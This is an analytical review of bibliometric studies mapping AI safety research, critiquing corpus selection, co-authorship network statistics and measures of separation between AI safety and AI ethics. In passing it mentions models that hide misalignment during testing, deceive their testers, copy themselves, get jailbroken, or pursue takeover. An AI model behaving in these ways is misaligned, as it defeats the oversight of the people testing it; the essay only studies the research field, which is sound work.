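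The choice of preprints may also have hidden links to the rest of machine learning. Kirchner and colleagues extended a bibliography, probably the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (TAI stands for transformative AI). A reader objected that the database favoured work from safety organisations. It included most of DeepMind's papers on adversarial robustness but left out very similar papers by other researchers, even though some of the DeepMind papers were follow-ups to one of the omitted papers. A corpus that includes a follow-up but not the original loses a citation link between a safety group and outside researchers.

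Kirchner and colleagues then trained a classifier to find alignment papers they had missed, which added 4,621 preprints, more than six times the original number. The classifier was only moderately accurate. Given one alignment paper and one paper that an alignment paper had merely cited, it ranked the alignment paper higher 75% of the time. Including the added preprints lowers the forum's share of the articles from 75% to 29%, so how much alignment research looks like a forum community depends heavily on which preprints are counted.

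An annual hand-sorted review of technical safety research had about 800 links in 2025. Its compilers also tried automatic clustering, but kept their own categories because they didn't think the clusters were very good.

### What counts as an AI safety paper?

The largest recent map of conference research covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers).

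The model also sorted the safety papers into 17 subdomains. Interpretability was the largest, with 28% of them, followed by alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only nine papers covered AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is untrustworthy, and only five covered "model organisms", models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it, though alignment researchers discuss both subjects a great deal. The map's creators point out that the data exclude workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work.

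*Whose Safety?* (2026) also sorts safety papers by subdomain, but its results differ for the early years. It reports that interpretability and understanding made up 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 and 32.5% in 2025. In the classification of papers from the three conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. The two studies defined safety and its subdomains independently, and with so few papers, a small difference in labelling can change which subdomain is largest.

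The same problem affects the most striking number in *Whose Safety?*. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The smallest total that fits both of the 2020 percentages is 34 papers, including six on agent foundations. If that is the true total, the number of agent foundations papers may have stayed about the same while the rest of the field grew. *Whose Safety?* warns that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers.

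Searching for a phrase gives a very different literature. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, analysed 608 Scopus records containing "AI safety" or "safe AI". The University of Louisville and Oxford tie for the most papers, with 25 each, while Google and DeepMind have seven each. Roman Yampolskiy, who works at Louisville, also has 25. The records include 17 papers from NeurIPS and eight from the series that publishes ICML, whereas the conference classification found 585 safety papers at the three conferences by the end of 2024. Evidently, most research on safety topics either doesn't use these phrases or isn't indexed by Scopus.

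The clusters also depend on the corpus. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps words that occur together in peer-reviewed safety papers and finds four clusters: human and social concerns, the safe control of agents, machine learning methods, and cybersecurity. None closely resembles "alignment foundations", the largest cluster in the map built mainly from forum posts. The paper concludes that AI safety is a natural extension of traditional technological safety, which is a fair description of the peer-reviewed papers it covers.

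The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety-related articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all AI research. Its definition includes anything close to safety or security. The clusters named in an earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, include algorithmic fairness and gender bias.

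| Map | How publications were chosen | Publications | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship network | By hand, from what practitioners treat as essential reading | 200 | Joint authorship |
| Azmi and colleagues | Two phrases in Scopus | 608 | Shared keywords and joint authorship |
| Conference classification | A language model's reading of titles and abstracts | 2,328 | Topics and institutional ties |
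| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment Forum posts and bibliographies | 2,845 | Similarity of text |
| Toner and Acharya | Keywords, then whole citation clusters | 15,197 | Membership of citation clusters |
| ETO | A trained classifier | about 45,000 | Topics, countries and organisations |

The largest corpus is more than 200 times the size of the smallest, so two researchers could agree that "AI safety" is tightly knit, or that it is scattered, while studying almost entirely different papers.

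### Labs, universities and the people between them

The co-authorship network is the only map built to show collaboration across the field's institutions. Anna Thieser and a colleague, doctoral students in social science, posted a draft on an online forum and asked readers to check the data. They started from landmark papers published between 2015 and 2025, looked for more through social media, forums and the work of prominent researchers, and compared their selection with four expert reading lists. The 200 papers they collected have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

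Over 95% of the authors belong to the giant component, which is weak evidence for the students' interpretation that the community is densely connected. Each paper links all of its authors to each other, and these papers average at least nine authors. Joining 200 papers into one component takes at most 199 shared authors, and far fewer if some of them wrote many of the papers. The students also found papers partly by following prominent researchers, which tends to pick up papers with authors in common.

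Academic and company authors form separate clusters within the component. To find the people who connect them, the students calculated betweenness centrality, the share of shortest routes in the network that pass through a person. Authors with more than one affiliation make up less than 10% of the network but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most of them had moved between academia and industry mid-career.

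These two percentages are consistent only if many authors are tied at the 75th percentile. A tenth of the 1,815 authors is about 180 people, who can make up 60% of a group of at most 300, but a quarter of all authors would be 454. The ties probably occur because most authors have a betweenness of zero. Anyone with a single paper in the corpus scores zero, because that person's co-authors are all linked directly to each other.

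That explanation weakens the finding about bridges. The students counted affiliations across papers, so an author generally needed at least two papers in the corpus to show a change of job, and needed at least two to have any betweenness. Part of the pattern would therefore appear even if changing jobs had no effect on whom people work with. A better test would compare authors who changed jobs with authors who wrote the same number of papers but did not.

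The assortativity between institutions is 0.087, where 0 means that universities, companies and nonprofits collaborate across types as often as chance predicts. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the most papers, but elite universities rank well above them in eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions linked to other high-scoring institutions. The students conclude that the labs are more insular. They describe AI safety as a "trading zone", where different kinds of institution exchange knowledge and money while staying independent.

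However, the network of institutions leaves out papers written within one institution, because they create no link. If a lab writes 40 papers alone and 10 with universities, all of its links go to universities, although 80% of its papers have no outside author. Leaving out in-house work therefore makes assortativity look lower than the field's habits would suggest. Assortativity also tends towards 0 when one group is much smaller than the others, as frontier labs are here, so 0.087 is compatible with labs strongly preferring to work with each other.

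Readers of the draft mostly objected to the choice of papers. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, thought 200 papers was too few. MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and Kidd estimated that adding papers from similar programmes would bring the corpus to 400 or 500. These programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which could explain why universities look so central. The students agreed this was possible, since a fellow might list a graduate school as an affiliation, and said they would check.

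Another reader, josh l, suggested citation analysis, noting that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" alone has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar. Thieser replied that they had considered it but could not find a convincing way to weight citations by age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints, and that citations are more ambiguous than joint authorship. They also planned to study a comparison field, perhaps AI capabilities research or blockchain mechanism design. Without one, nobody can tell whether the structure they found is specific to AI safety.

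The project seems to have continued. The abstract for *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a talk scheduled for a sociology conference on 9 August 2026, also describes a "purposive corpus" of AI safety publications in which individual researchers connect academic and for-profit institutions. The abstract gives no new figures.

The conference classification offers some evidence against the idea that labs are insular. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers in the classification but led only 42, so other institutions led about 60% of them. That share is somewhat exaggerated because the method tended to credit universities and nonprofits over companies as the leading institution. The two results can both be true if labs publish joint work at conferences and release much of their in-house work elsewhere.

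Safety topics have also spread beyond organisations dedicated to safety. In the same data, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a verified tie to a safety organisation, programme or funder on a fixed list. The share with such a tie fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16%, in 2026. The dataset's creators estimate that they missed around 10% of the ties, which would barely change these shares. But about half of all the safety papers are on alignment training, adversarial robustness, red-teaming or safeguards, which any company selling a chatbot has commercial reasons to study. Many outsiders now work on safety topics, but the falling share doesn't show whether they draw on the older safety literature.

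AI companies and universities also differ in what they study. Strauss, Moure and colleagues, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while its attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined. A lack of citations between the two groups would therefore partly reflect a division of labour.

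### Do the subfields cite each other?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports 83.1% homophily for the division between AI safety and AI ethics. No comparable figure seems to exist for links among safety's own subfields, such as interpretability, governance and agent foundations. The conference classification paper lists citation flow as future work.

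One paper, by Azmi and colleagues, reports that technical papers are mostly cited by other technical papers, while governance papers form relatively isolated clusters with "less than 10% cross-referencing". Its methods section describes keyword maps, co-author maps and citation totals, but no procedure for counting references between clusters. A keyword cluster is a group of words, so counting these references would also have required assigning each paper to a cluster.

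Even if the figure is right, its meaning depends on which papers' references it describes. Social sciences and humanities make up about 14% of the corpus by subject label. If less than 10% of technical papers' references went to governance papers, that would be only slightly below chance, but the same share of governance papers' references going to technical papers would indicate extreme separation.

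The best documented dispute between subfields concerns mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Many of its early researchers came from the AI safety community and published online. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which develops software to handle human language, had already been studying the inner workings of language models for years. *Mechanistic?* (2024) recounts the dispute that followed when the newer group began publishing at academic conferences. One NLP researcher complained that a paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents. Others accused the newcomers of reinventing or rediscovering existing tools.

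These complaints are good evidence that some papers missed earlier work, but they all come from one side and don't show how often this happened. Measuring that would require comparing the share of mechanistic interpretability papers' references that go to NLP interpretability, and the share in the other direction, with an expected value. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) uses citations, but to study how much interpretability research has influenced the rest of NLP.

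In the CSET map, Toner and Acharya found a cluster about extracting decision rules from neural networks, separate from the main interpretability cluster. They also considered and rejected a cluster of 548 NLP papers, some of which examined how networks represent language. By about 2021, then, interpretability research was already spread over several citation clusters, and some of the NLP work was outside the main one. This evidence predates most of the growth in mechanistic interpretability, so it cannot settle the later dispute. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) describes explainability research as spread over communities that rarely interact or share venues, and reports that citation behaviour differs significantly between fields. The first claim is part of its explanation of why the literature is hard to collect, not a measured result.

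The split is now hard to measure because the groups are hard to define. According to *Mechanistic?*, many NLP researchers have started to call their own work "mechanistic interpretability" to take part in the conversation. A corpus chosen by that phrase would mix the two communities, and the split could seem to close even if nobody changed whom they cite. The conference classification described above instead builds a boundary into the data, because it puts "interpretability" under safety and explainable AI in a different class.

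Scopus would be a poor source for this work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found only 23 publications from 2024 there that matched "mechanistic interpretability". *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found 657 arXiv papers from 2025 using a broader search that also covered two common techniques, sparse autoencoders and probing. The differences in year and search terms are probably too small to explain the gap.

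### Has anyone outside alignment used its frameworks?

Alignment researchers have proposed many theories and frameworks. Mesa-optimisation is the idea that training can produce a model that pursues its own goal, which may differ from the one it was trained on. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human judge can decide. The natural abstractions hypothesis holds that different minds will arrive at many of the same basic concepts, and corrigibility is the property of accepting correction or shutdown. No one seems to have published a count of how many publications use any of these four ideas without an originator among the authors.

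The closest evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* draws on a table of 323 hand-collected events in the field's history and counts of arXiv papers by keyword. Its count for RLHF rose from 25 papers in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the technique became standard for training language models.

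Nearly all of these papers must be by outsiders. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), which the genealogy treats as a main source of RLHF, had six authors, who would each have had to write about 300 papers in 2025 to produce that year's total themselves. RLHF is therefore a clear case of outside reuse, though the count also includes papers that only mention it.

The adoption of RLHF outside alignment research is weaker evidence about alignment's theories. RLHF is a training method, and companies adopted it because it made their products better. An engineer can use it without having a view on whether advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals. The idea of learning a goal from people is also older than alignment research. The most cited works in CSET's reward learning clusters are a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations and two papers on inverse reinforcement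 learning (inferring a goal from behaviour) from 2000 and 2004. So the method that outsiders adopted from alignment was one that alignment researchers had partly adapted from robotics.

Some of the growth in the count also comes from a change of name. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records no event for "reward modeling" after 2017, but notes that the work continued under the RLHF label. A count of theory names would make this look like one idea disappearing and another suddenly succeeding.

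The maps give only indirect evidence about the more theoretical frameworks. The conference classification found 27 papers on agent foundations and 34 on scheming and deception in eight years, so few papers at those venues could be testing such theories directly. In 2020, Juric and colleagues called mesa-optimisation important for long-term research but noted that nobody had yet shown its relevance to current practice. Five authors wrote up to 45% of the articles in the alignment foundations cluster, so even when a framework has many posts, most could easily be by its originators.

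An ordinary citation database would miss much of any reuse that exists. John Wentworth, one of those five authors, developed the natural abstractions hypothesis largely in forum posts, and forum writers usually link to each other's posts without adding formal references. OpenAlex could therefore have no record of the link between those posts and a paper that built on them.

A recorded citation may only mention a theory. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) repeatedly cites the 2019 paper that introduced mesa-optimisation, including to support the claim that a model might hide its misalignment during testing. Navaie did not co-write the 2019 paper, so this counts as outside attention, but Navaie's paper does not test the theory.

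### A pilot study of research practices

Subfields can also differ in what their members treat as good evidence. Navaie designed a study of these differences and piloted it on ten alignment papers, all coded by one person. Four papers were about RLHF, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about mechanistic interpretability and one about robustness. The full study will have at least 30 papers and a second coder.

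All four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none of the other six did. Navaie concludes that worst-case testing is concentrated in a few subcommunities. If the four papers with such results had been scattered among the ten at random, the chance of this exact pattern would be 1 in 210. But red-teaming and robustness papers are about adversarial testing, as Navaie acknowledges, so the pattern mostly follows from how the papers were grouped. It would be more informative to know whether RLHF researchers cite red-teaming studies of their own methods.

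The pilot also found that none of the ten papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. Navaie regards this as the strongest result because, even with ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share reaches only 27.8%. But other people usually can't replicate a new result until it is published, so the marker detects checks that the authors arranged before publication and misses any that came later. To find those, a researcher would have to read the papers that cite the original.

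A separate audit in the same article scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on eight principles. According to the text, independent verification scored near zero in every subfield, but the results table gives averages of 0 for red-teaming, 0.75 for RLHF, and 1 for both mechanistic interpretability and robustness. The last two subfields have one paper each. Neither exercise is large enough to show how practices differ between alignment's subfields.

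## How separate are AI safety and AI ethics research?

Researchers have measured the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics more closely than any boundary inside AI safety. AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions, mostly from systems already in use. They have argued that worrying about speculative catastrophes diverts money and talent from people AI is harming now. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to build into a system.

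Two studies have tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. One looks at who writes papers together, and the other uses a language model to judge whether papers in one field discuss the other field. Both find a real divide, but their headline figures make it look wider than the underlying data do.

### Who writes with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller posted *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* in December 2025. They began with 102,329 papers that 12 conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four cover AI in general, five cover natural language processing, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. They kept the 11,831 papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms (such as "reward hacking") or 102 ethics terms (such as "algorithmic bias"). They then used a language model to remove papers that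 were not mainly about either field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

The filter seems to have worked well. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and the model agreed with one of them on 109 and with the other on 113. (The two people agreed with each other on 111. The paper calls this a kappa of 0.925, but 0.925 is just 111 divided by 120, with no correction for chance.)

Roytburg and Miller used the language model only to decide whether a paper belonged in the corpus. They then scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that were safety terms. They labeled the 2,874 papers with a score of 1 as safety, the 2,959 with a score of 0 as ethics, and the 609 in between as mixed. They scored each author in the same way, by combining the scores of all the author's papers.

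The co-authorship network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the corpus. Of these, 1,233 (27%) have published only on safety, 1,003 (22%) only on ethics, and 2,328 (51%) on both, so it is odd to describe the network as split in two.

However, papers and authors can easily be labeled mixed. "Transparency" is an ethics keyword and "AI transparency" is a safety keyword, so a paper that uses the longer phrase matches both lists. The safety list also includes the everyday words "testing" and "validation". An author needs only one mixed paper to be labeled mixed.

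The 51% share of mixed authors is lower than chance would produce. If authors picked their papers at random from the corpus, about 59% of those with exactly two papers would be mixed, and the share would be higher for authors with more papers. Authors do specialise, but many not completely.

### What the 83.1% counts

The study's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations join two people from the same field. The figures for each field are lower, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. Roytburg and Miller don't explain the difference, but it comes from counting each cross-field collaboration once in the overall total and once in each field's total.

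If 47 of every 100 links join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors, and 17 join one of each, then 83 stay inside a field. Safety authors have 47 + 17 = 64 links, of which 47 (73%) are with each other. Ethics authors have 36 + 17 = 53 links, of which 36 (68%) are with each other. Both percentages are below 83% because each cross-field link counts once overall but in both fields' totals. Without rounding, this calculation reproduces all three published numbers, and it matches the other rows of the same table to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

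This arithmetic works only if every link belongs to one of the three types, which leaves it unclear how mixed authors were counted. The count can't have left them out, because homophily would then be 100% by definition. A pure safety author has no papers that match an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has none that match a safety keyword. Any paper they wrote together would therefore match no keywords, and the corpus contains no such papers.

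The count must include some authors who have published on both safety and ethics, presumably assigned to whichever field their papers leaned towards. The study is therefore wrong to describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

With these numbers of links, random rewiring would put about 51% of links inside a field. Assortativity, which corrects for chance, is therefore about 0.66, close to the 0.62 that Newman calculated for race among sexual partners in San Francisco. This would indicate strong separation if the labels were independent of the links.

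But the labels come from the same papers that create the links. When two people write a safety paper together, its keywords are added to both their scores, so they are likely to get the same label even if neither specialises. Suppose half of all papers are about safety, each author has written two papers with subjects chosen by coin toss, and a coin toss also decides the label of anyone with one paper of each kind. Each co-author of a safety paper then has a 3/4 chance of a safety label. The chance that two co-authors have the same label is (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%, even though nobody specialises.

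Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling authors' labels and by rewiring the links, and found it far above chance both times. Neither test recreates this effect, because both break the connection between a person's label and their papers. Shuffling the papers' labels and then recalculating the authors' labels would have been fairer. The gap between 62.5% and 83.1% suggests that the separation would survive that test but look smaller.

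They also built a network of papers, where two papers are linked if they share an author. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, which gives an assortativity of about 0.40. They conclude that a few bridging authors make the literature look more integrated than its authors are. But a safety paper and an ethics paper are linked only if someone wrote both, and about 29% of links are of this kind. The author network has to assign each such person to one field, so the paper network is arguably the better record of how often people work in both.

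### Does the connection depend on a few people?

The study's second claim is that contact between the fields is fragile. Roytburg and Miller calculated how many of the shortest routes through the network from safety authors to ethics authors pass through the authors with the most co-authors. The table compares the real network with the two randomised versions.

| Authors with the most co-authors | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
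|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (about 46 people) | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% (about 228 people) | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after deleting the 200 best connected | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The comparison with shuffled labels matters most. Shuffling leaves the network unchanged and picks the "safety" and "ethics" authors at random. The top 1% of authors still carry 52.9% of the routes between these arbitrary groups, so they are hubs for the whole network. Routes between the real fields depend slightly more on top authors, by 5 percentage points for the top 1% and less than 2 for the top 5%. These differences are statistically significant, but too small to support the idea that a handful of brokers connect safety and ethics in particular. The larger gap with the rewired network shows that co-authorship in this corpus as a whole relies heavily on prolific people.

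The study's table contradicts its claim that the connection between the fields also collapses faster than in the randomised networks when the best-connected authors are deleted. After 200 deletions, the share of routes passing through the top 5% falls by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. The share for the top 1% drops to 0.0% after 100 deletions in all three networks. Although the study treats this drop in the real network as a sign of extreme fragility, it almost certainly occurs because the top 1% were among the 100 people deleted.

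According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but the 88.1% in the table is for the top 5% of authors. The sentence in the abstract is unchanged in the version published in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI.

Deleting 400 well-connected people raises homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%. This is better evidence that prolific authors account for much of the crossing between fields. Someone with 15 papers has more chances to write on both subjects than someone with two papers, so the same would probably happen between any two neighbouring subjects.

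### How many steps apart?

The third measure is the share of pairs of authors who are connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller highlight the 16.9% connection rate between safety and ethics authors at five steps, which is below the 21.5% they get from shuffled labels. But ethics authors are even less connected to each other (15.0%), and the same is true at seven steps. The ethics side is a loose collection of groups, several of which reach each other no more easily than they reach safety researchers. The study compares the cross-field rate with the average of the two within-field rates, which hides this. Even so, that difference is no longer statistically significant at seven steps.

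The 21.5% baseline may also be too high. Shuffling labels within a set of authors gives, on average, the share of all pairs in that set who are connected. For the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors, the figures in the table imply a share of about 18.6%. The higher figure suggests that the shuffle also gave labels to mixed authors, who are likely to be better connected. Against 18.6%, the shortfall between the fields is less than 2 points rather than almost 5.

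Some of that shortfall is also built in, since a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never be one step apart. Overall, the study suggests that researchers tend to stick to one of these fields and to write with others in the same field. But the two groups belong to one network, and they are not much further from each other than ethics researchers are from one another.

### Do the papers discuss each other?

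In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026; posted in March, substantially revised in October), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the content of papers instead. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The ethics papers are everything published since 2018 at the two main AI ethics conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). Safety has no comparable conference, so they combined 383 papers from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, with about 1,400 from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers.

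A language model read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses the other field, 2 if it mentions it in passing, 3 if the other field is a major thread, and 4 if it is the main topic. The integration score measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. Combining the scores gives four modes. The counts by field are calculated from the published percentages.

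| Mode | What the papers do | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Neither engage nor integrate much | – | – | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Integrate, but with little direct engagement | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Engage and integrate | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Engage, but integrate little | 26 | 6 | 32 |

95.4% of papers are disengaged, and 59 (1.7%) bridge the fields. The model also recorded whether each paper refers to the other field or its literature at all, and 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never do. Roughly a third of all papers refer to the other field, most of them only in passing.

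The 95.4% depends on a demanding definition of engagement. Under the instructions to the model, a shared topic does not count. An ethics paper that studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, or a safety paper that covers fairness, scores 1 for engagement unless it discusses the other field as a field. Few papers in any subject discuss the positions of a neighbouring field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as "a deliberate refusal to engage", but a paper about a new way to test image classifiers can leave out the other field without refusing to engage with it. As with the study of agent-based models in biology, there is no comparison with a second pair of fields to show whether 95% is unusual.

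The safety corpus also contains a lot of ordinary machine learning. The largest group in the earlier review consists of papers about noise and outliers in data, and the papers from company websites include one on generating images in fewer steps. Many AI safety researchers would not recognise these papers as part of their field. There is no reason to expect such papers to mention ethics, so including them makes safety research look more disengaged from ethics.

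### How reliable are the scores?

To check the model, the researchers scored 272 papers themselves. Their agreement with the model, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, so they and the model often disagreed. The researchers then reconsidered their scores in light of the model's explanations, and kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report the higher figures as the result of independent human verification. Only the first scores were independent, since a person who revises a score after reading a fluent explanation may accept that explanation even if it is wrong. Some of the changes probably corrected real mistakes, because it is easy to overlook a paragraph about the other field in a long paper. The true reliability is therefore likely somewhere between the two sets of figures.

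This uncertainty hardly affects the finding that most papers are disengaged, but it could greatly change the counts for the small categories. If the model misclassified just 1% of the disengaged papers, another 34 would belong in the other three modes, which hold 163 papers in total. The count of 59 bridging papers could therefore easily be off by a third.

Of the 32 confrontational papers in the table, 26 come from the ethics conferences. This could mean that ethics researchers criticise safety more than the reverse. It could also reflect where people publish criticism. FAccT and AIES welcome critical essays, while safety researchers might criticise AI ethics on forums or social media, which the corpus leaves out.

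### Problems they share

In a separate analysis, one of the researchers read every paper's title and abstract and assigned the paper up to three categories of risk and up to three of mitigation. Each field had its own list of categories, with 60 kinds of risk on the ethics list and 56 on the safety list. The researcher could choose from both lists, so the results show how often papers in one field deal with problems on the other field's list.

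AI safety and AI ethics papers fairly often cover each other's problems, even when they never discuss the other field. Among these disengaged papers, ethics papers drew 17% of their problem categories from the safety lists, and safety papers drew 28% of theirs from the ethics lists. In bridging papers, the shares were 39% and 61%. Confrontational papers, which attack the other field, also cover its problems, with shares of 30% and 57%.

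Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh pick out seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

- systems whose decisions people can't interpret or explain
- systems whose requirements or abilities their designers have misjudged
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- weak governance
- a lack of openness about training data
- data that changes after a system has been trained
- malicious use

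AI ethics and AI safety researchers often ask different questions about the same topic. On explanations, ethics researchers ask whether someone turned down by an automated system gets a reason they can act on, while safety researchers want to see what a model is computing so that they can monitor or control it. On open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, ethics researchers tend to ask who is accountable, and safety researchers tend to ask how criminals might use the models. When data changes, safety researchers measure how much performance falls, and ethics researchers measure whether it falls more for some groups of people than for others.

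A shared category doesn't mean that either field could use the other's results, so it doesn't by itself show that they duplicate each other's work. The overlap is probably most useful for benchmarks, where both fields ask the same question. Among the 163 papers outside the disengaged mode, about three-quarters from each field discuss what evaluations can establish. One ethics paper argues that many benchmarks don't define what they claim to measure, and one safety paper finds that a method meant to detect truthfulness in a model may be detecting whether a sentence contains a negation. Both are arguments about validity, and a method that solved one problem would help with the other.

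Some problems are studied almost entirely in one field. Only ethics papers deal much with algorithmic management at work, environmental inequity, or the lack of any way to appeal against an automated decision. Only safety papers deal much with mesa-optimisation, collusion between AI systems, or models whose stated reasoning doesn't match what they are doing.

Papers that engage with the other field also tend to discuss its concerns without contributing to its technical work. Discrimination appears as a risk in 42–50% of papers in the three rarer modes, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. Techniques for measuring or reducing unfairness appear in 18–25% of papers in those modes, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. None of these differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and one person did all the coding, with no second coder to check it.

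### Is the gap closing?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also computed an embedding of every title and abstract and compared the two fields year by year. Their average similarity has increased. Safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper, but ethics papers have not moved closer to the average safety paper, so most of the change seems to be on the safety side.

They suggest that the fields may be converging, but also that language models may be making all scientific writing sound alike. A third possibility is that both fields now write mostly about language models. In 2019, a paper on fair lending and one on robots exploring safely had little vocabulary in common. Papers from 2025 on biased chatbots and on jailbreaking (tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards) share a great deal of vocabulary, even if their authors have never read each other's work. The safety corpus also combines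 two sources with different coverage. The earlier review stopped in November 2023, so later safety papers come only from the websites, and this change in sources could look like a trend in the research.

### Three measures, three answers

The two studies measure different things, so the same researcher can look connected in one and isolated in the other. Someone who writes one paper on gender bias in translation and another on jailbreaking is a mixed author in the co-authorship study, but if neither paper mentions the other field, both papers count as disengaged in the second study. Conversely, an essay attacking the idea of existential risk counts as strong engagement, even if its author has never worked with a safety researcher.

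Half of the repeat authors in the first study have published in both fields. In the second study, about a third of the papers refer to the other field, and fewer than one in twenty engage with it seriously. Even among disengaged papers, 17% of the categories in ethics papers and 28% of those in safety papers come from the other field's lists. The separation is strongest in explicit discussion and weakest in subject matter. The two fields resemble the invented economists and psychologists who study procrastination without citing each other, but more people move between them.

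The figures are not directly comparable, because the two studies define the fields differently. About a third of the papers in the co-authorship study come from natural language processing conferences, and its ethics terms include "hate speech", "misinformation" and "copyright". The other study defines ethics research as papers from two specialist conferences. A researcher who builds hate speech detectors therefore counts as an ethics researcher in the first study but is usually absent from the second.

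Neither study counts citations between the fields. However, *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper presented at a leading machine learning conference, twice describes Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study as having found high "citation homophily". Roytburg and Miller decided against using citations because they considered them noisy and an imperfect sign of influence. They also warned that their results do not show a lack of intellectual exchange. The closest evidence on citations is that 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers refer to the other field or its literature, which is well short of total isolation.

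The misreading matters in practice because Jha and colleagues use the finding to support recommending that conferences create separate submission tracks and reviewer pools for different kinds of alignment research. They reason that the clusters probably track separate areas of expertise, which is less clear if half of the active authors have published on both sides. They also equate AI safety in the study with preventing AI takeover, but the study's safety keywords include "explainability" and "out-of-distribution", which mostly concern the reliability of ordinary systems.

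### Should the fields be closer?

Roytburg and Miller drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They want joint conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with mixed review panels. They also propose shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model both to resist jailbreaking and to treat groups of people fairly. Their main argument is that the split has spread to policy. They say the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 is mostly about technical control and largely leaves out bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics cover fairness but not catastrophic risks. They also think each field has methods the other needs. Interpretability techniques could help auditors find out why a system discriminates, and ethics researchers have experience involving the public in design, which could help decide whose values an AI system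 should follow.

Jha and colleagues call these proposals premature, because the study shows that the communities are insular but not that their goals are compatible. They argue that the goals sometimes conflict. Reducing a language model's tendency to make things up helps limit misinformation, but it also makes the system more capable, which may increase the risk of AI takeover unless it comes with specific countermeasures. A model that knows more about its own situation may be more accurate, but also better at deceiving the people who test it. A single research programme can't serve both goals if an intervention helps one and hurts the other.

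They accept that some projects serve everyone, such as filtering harmful material out of training data or having outsiders evaluate models. But they point out that an auditor can test for the wrong thing, for example by checking whether a model can copy itself when the concern is demographic bias. They report finding no positive argument in the literature that the goals are broadly complementary.

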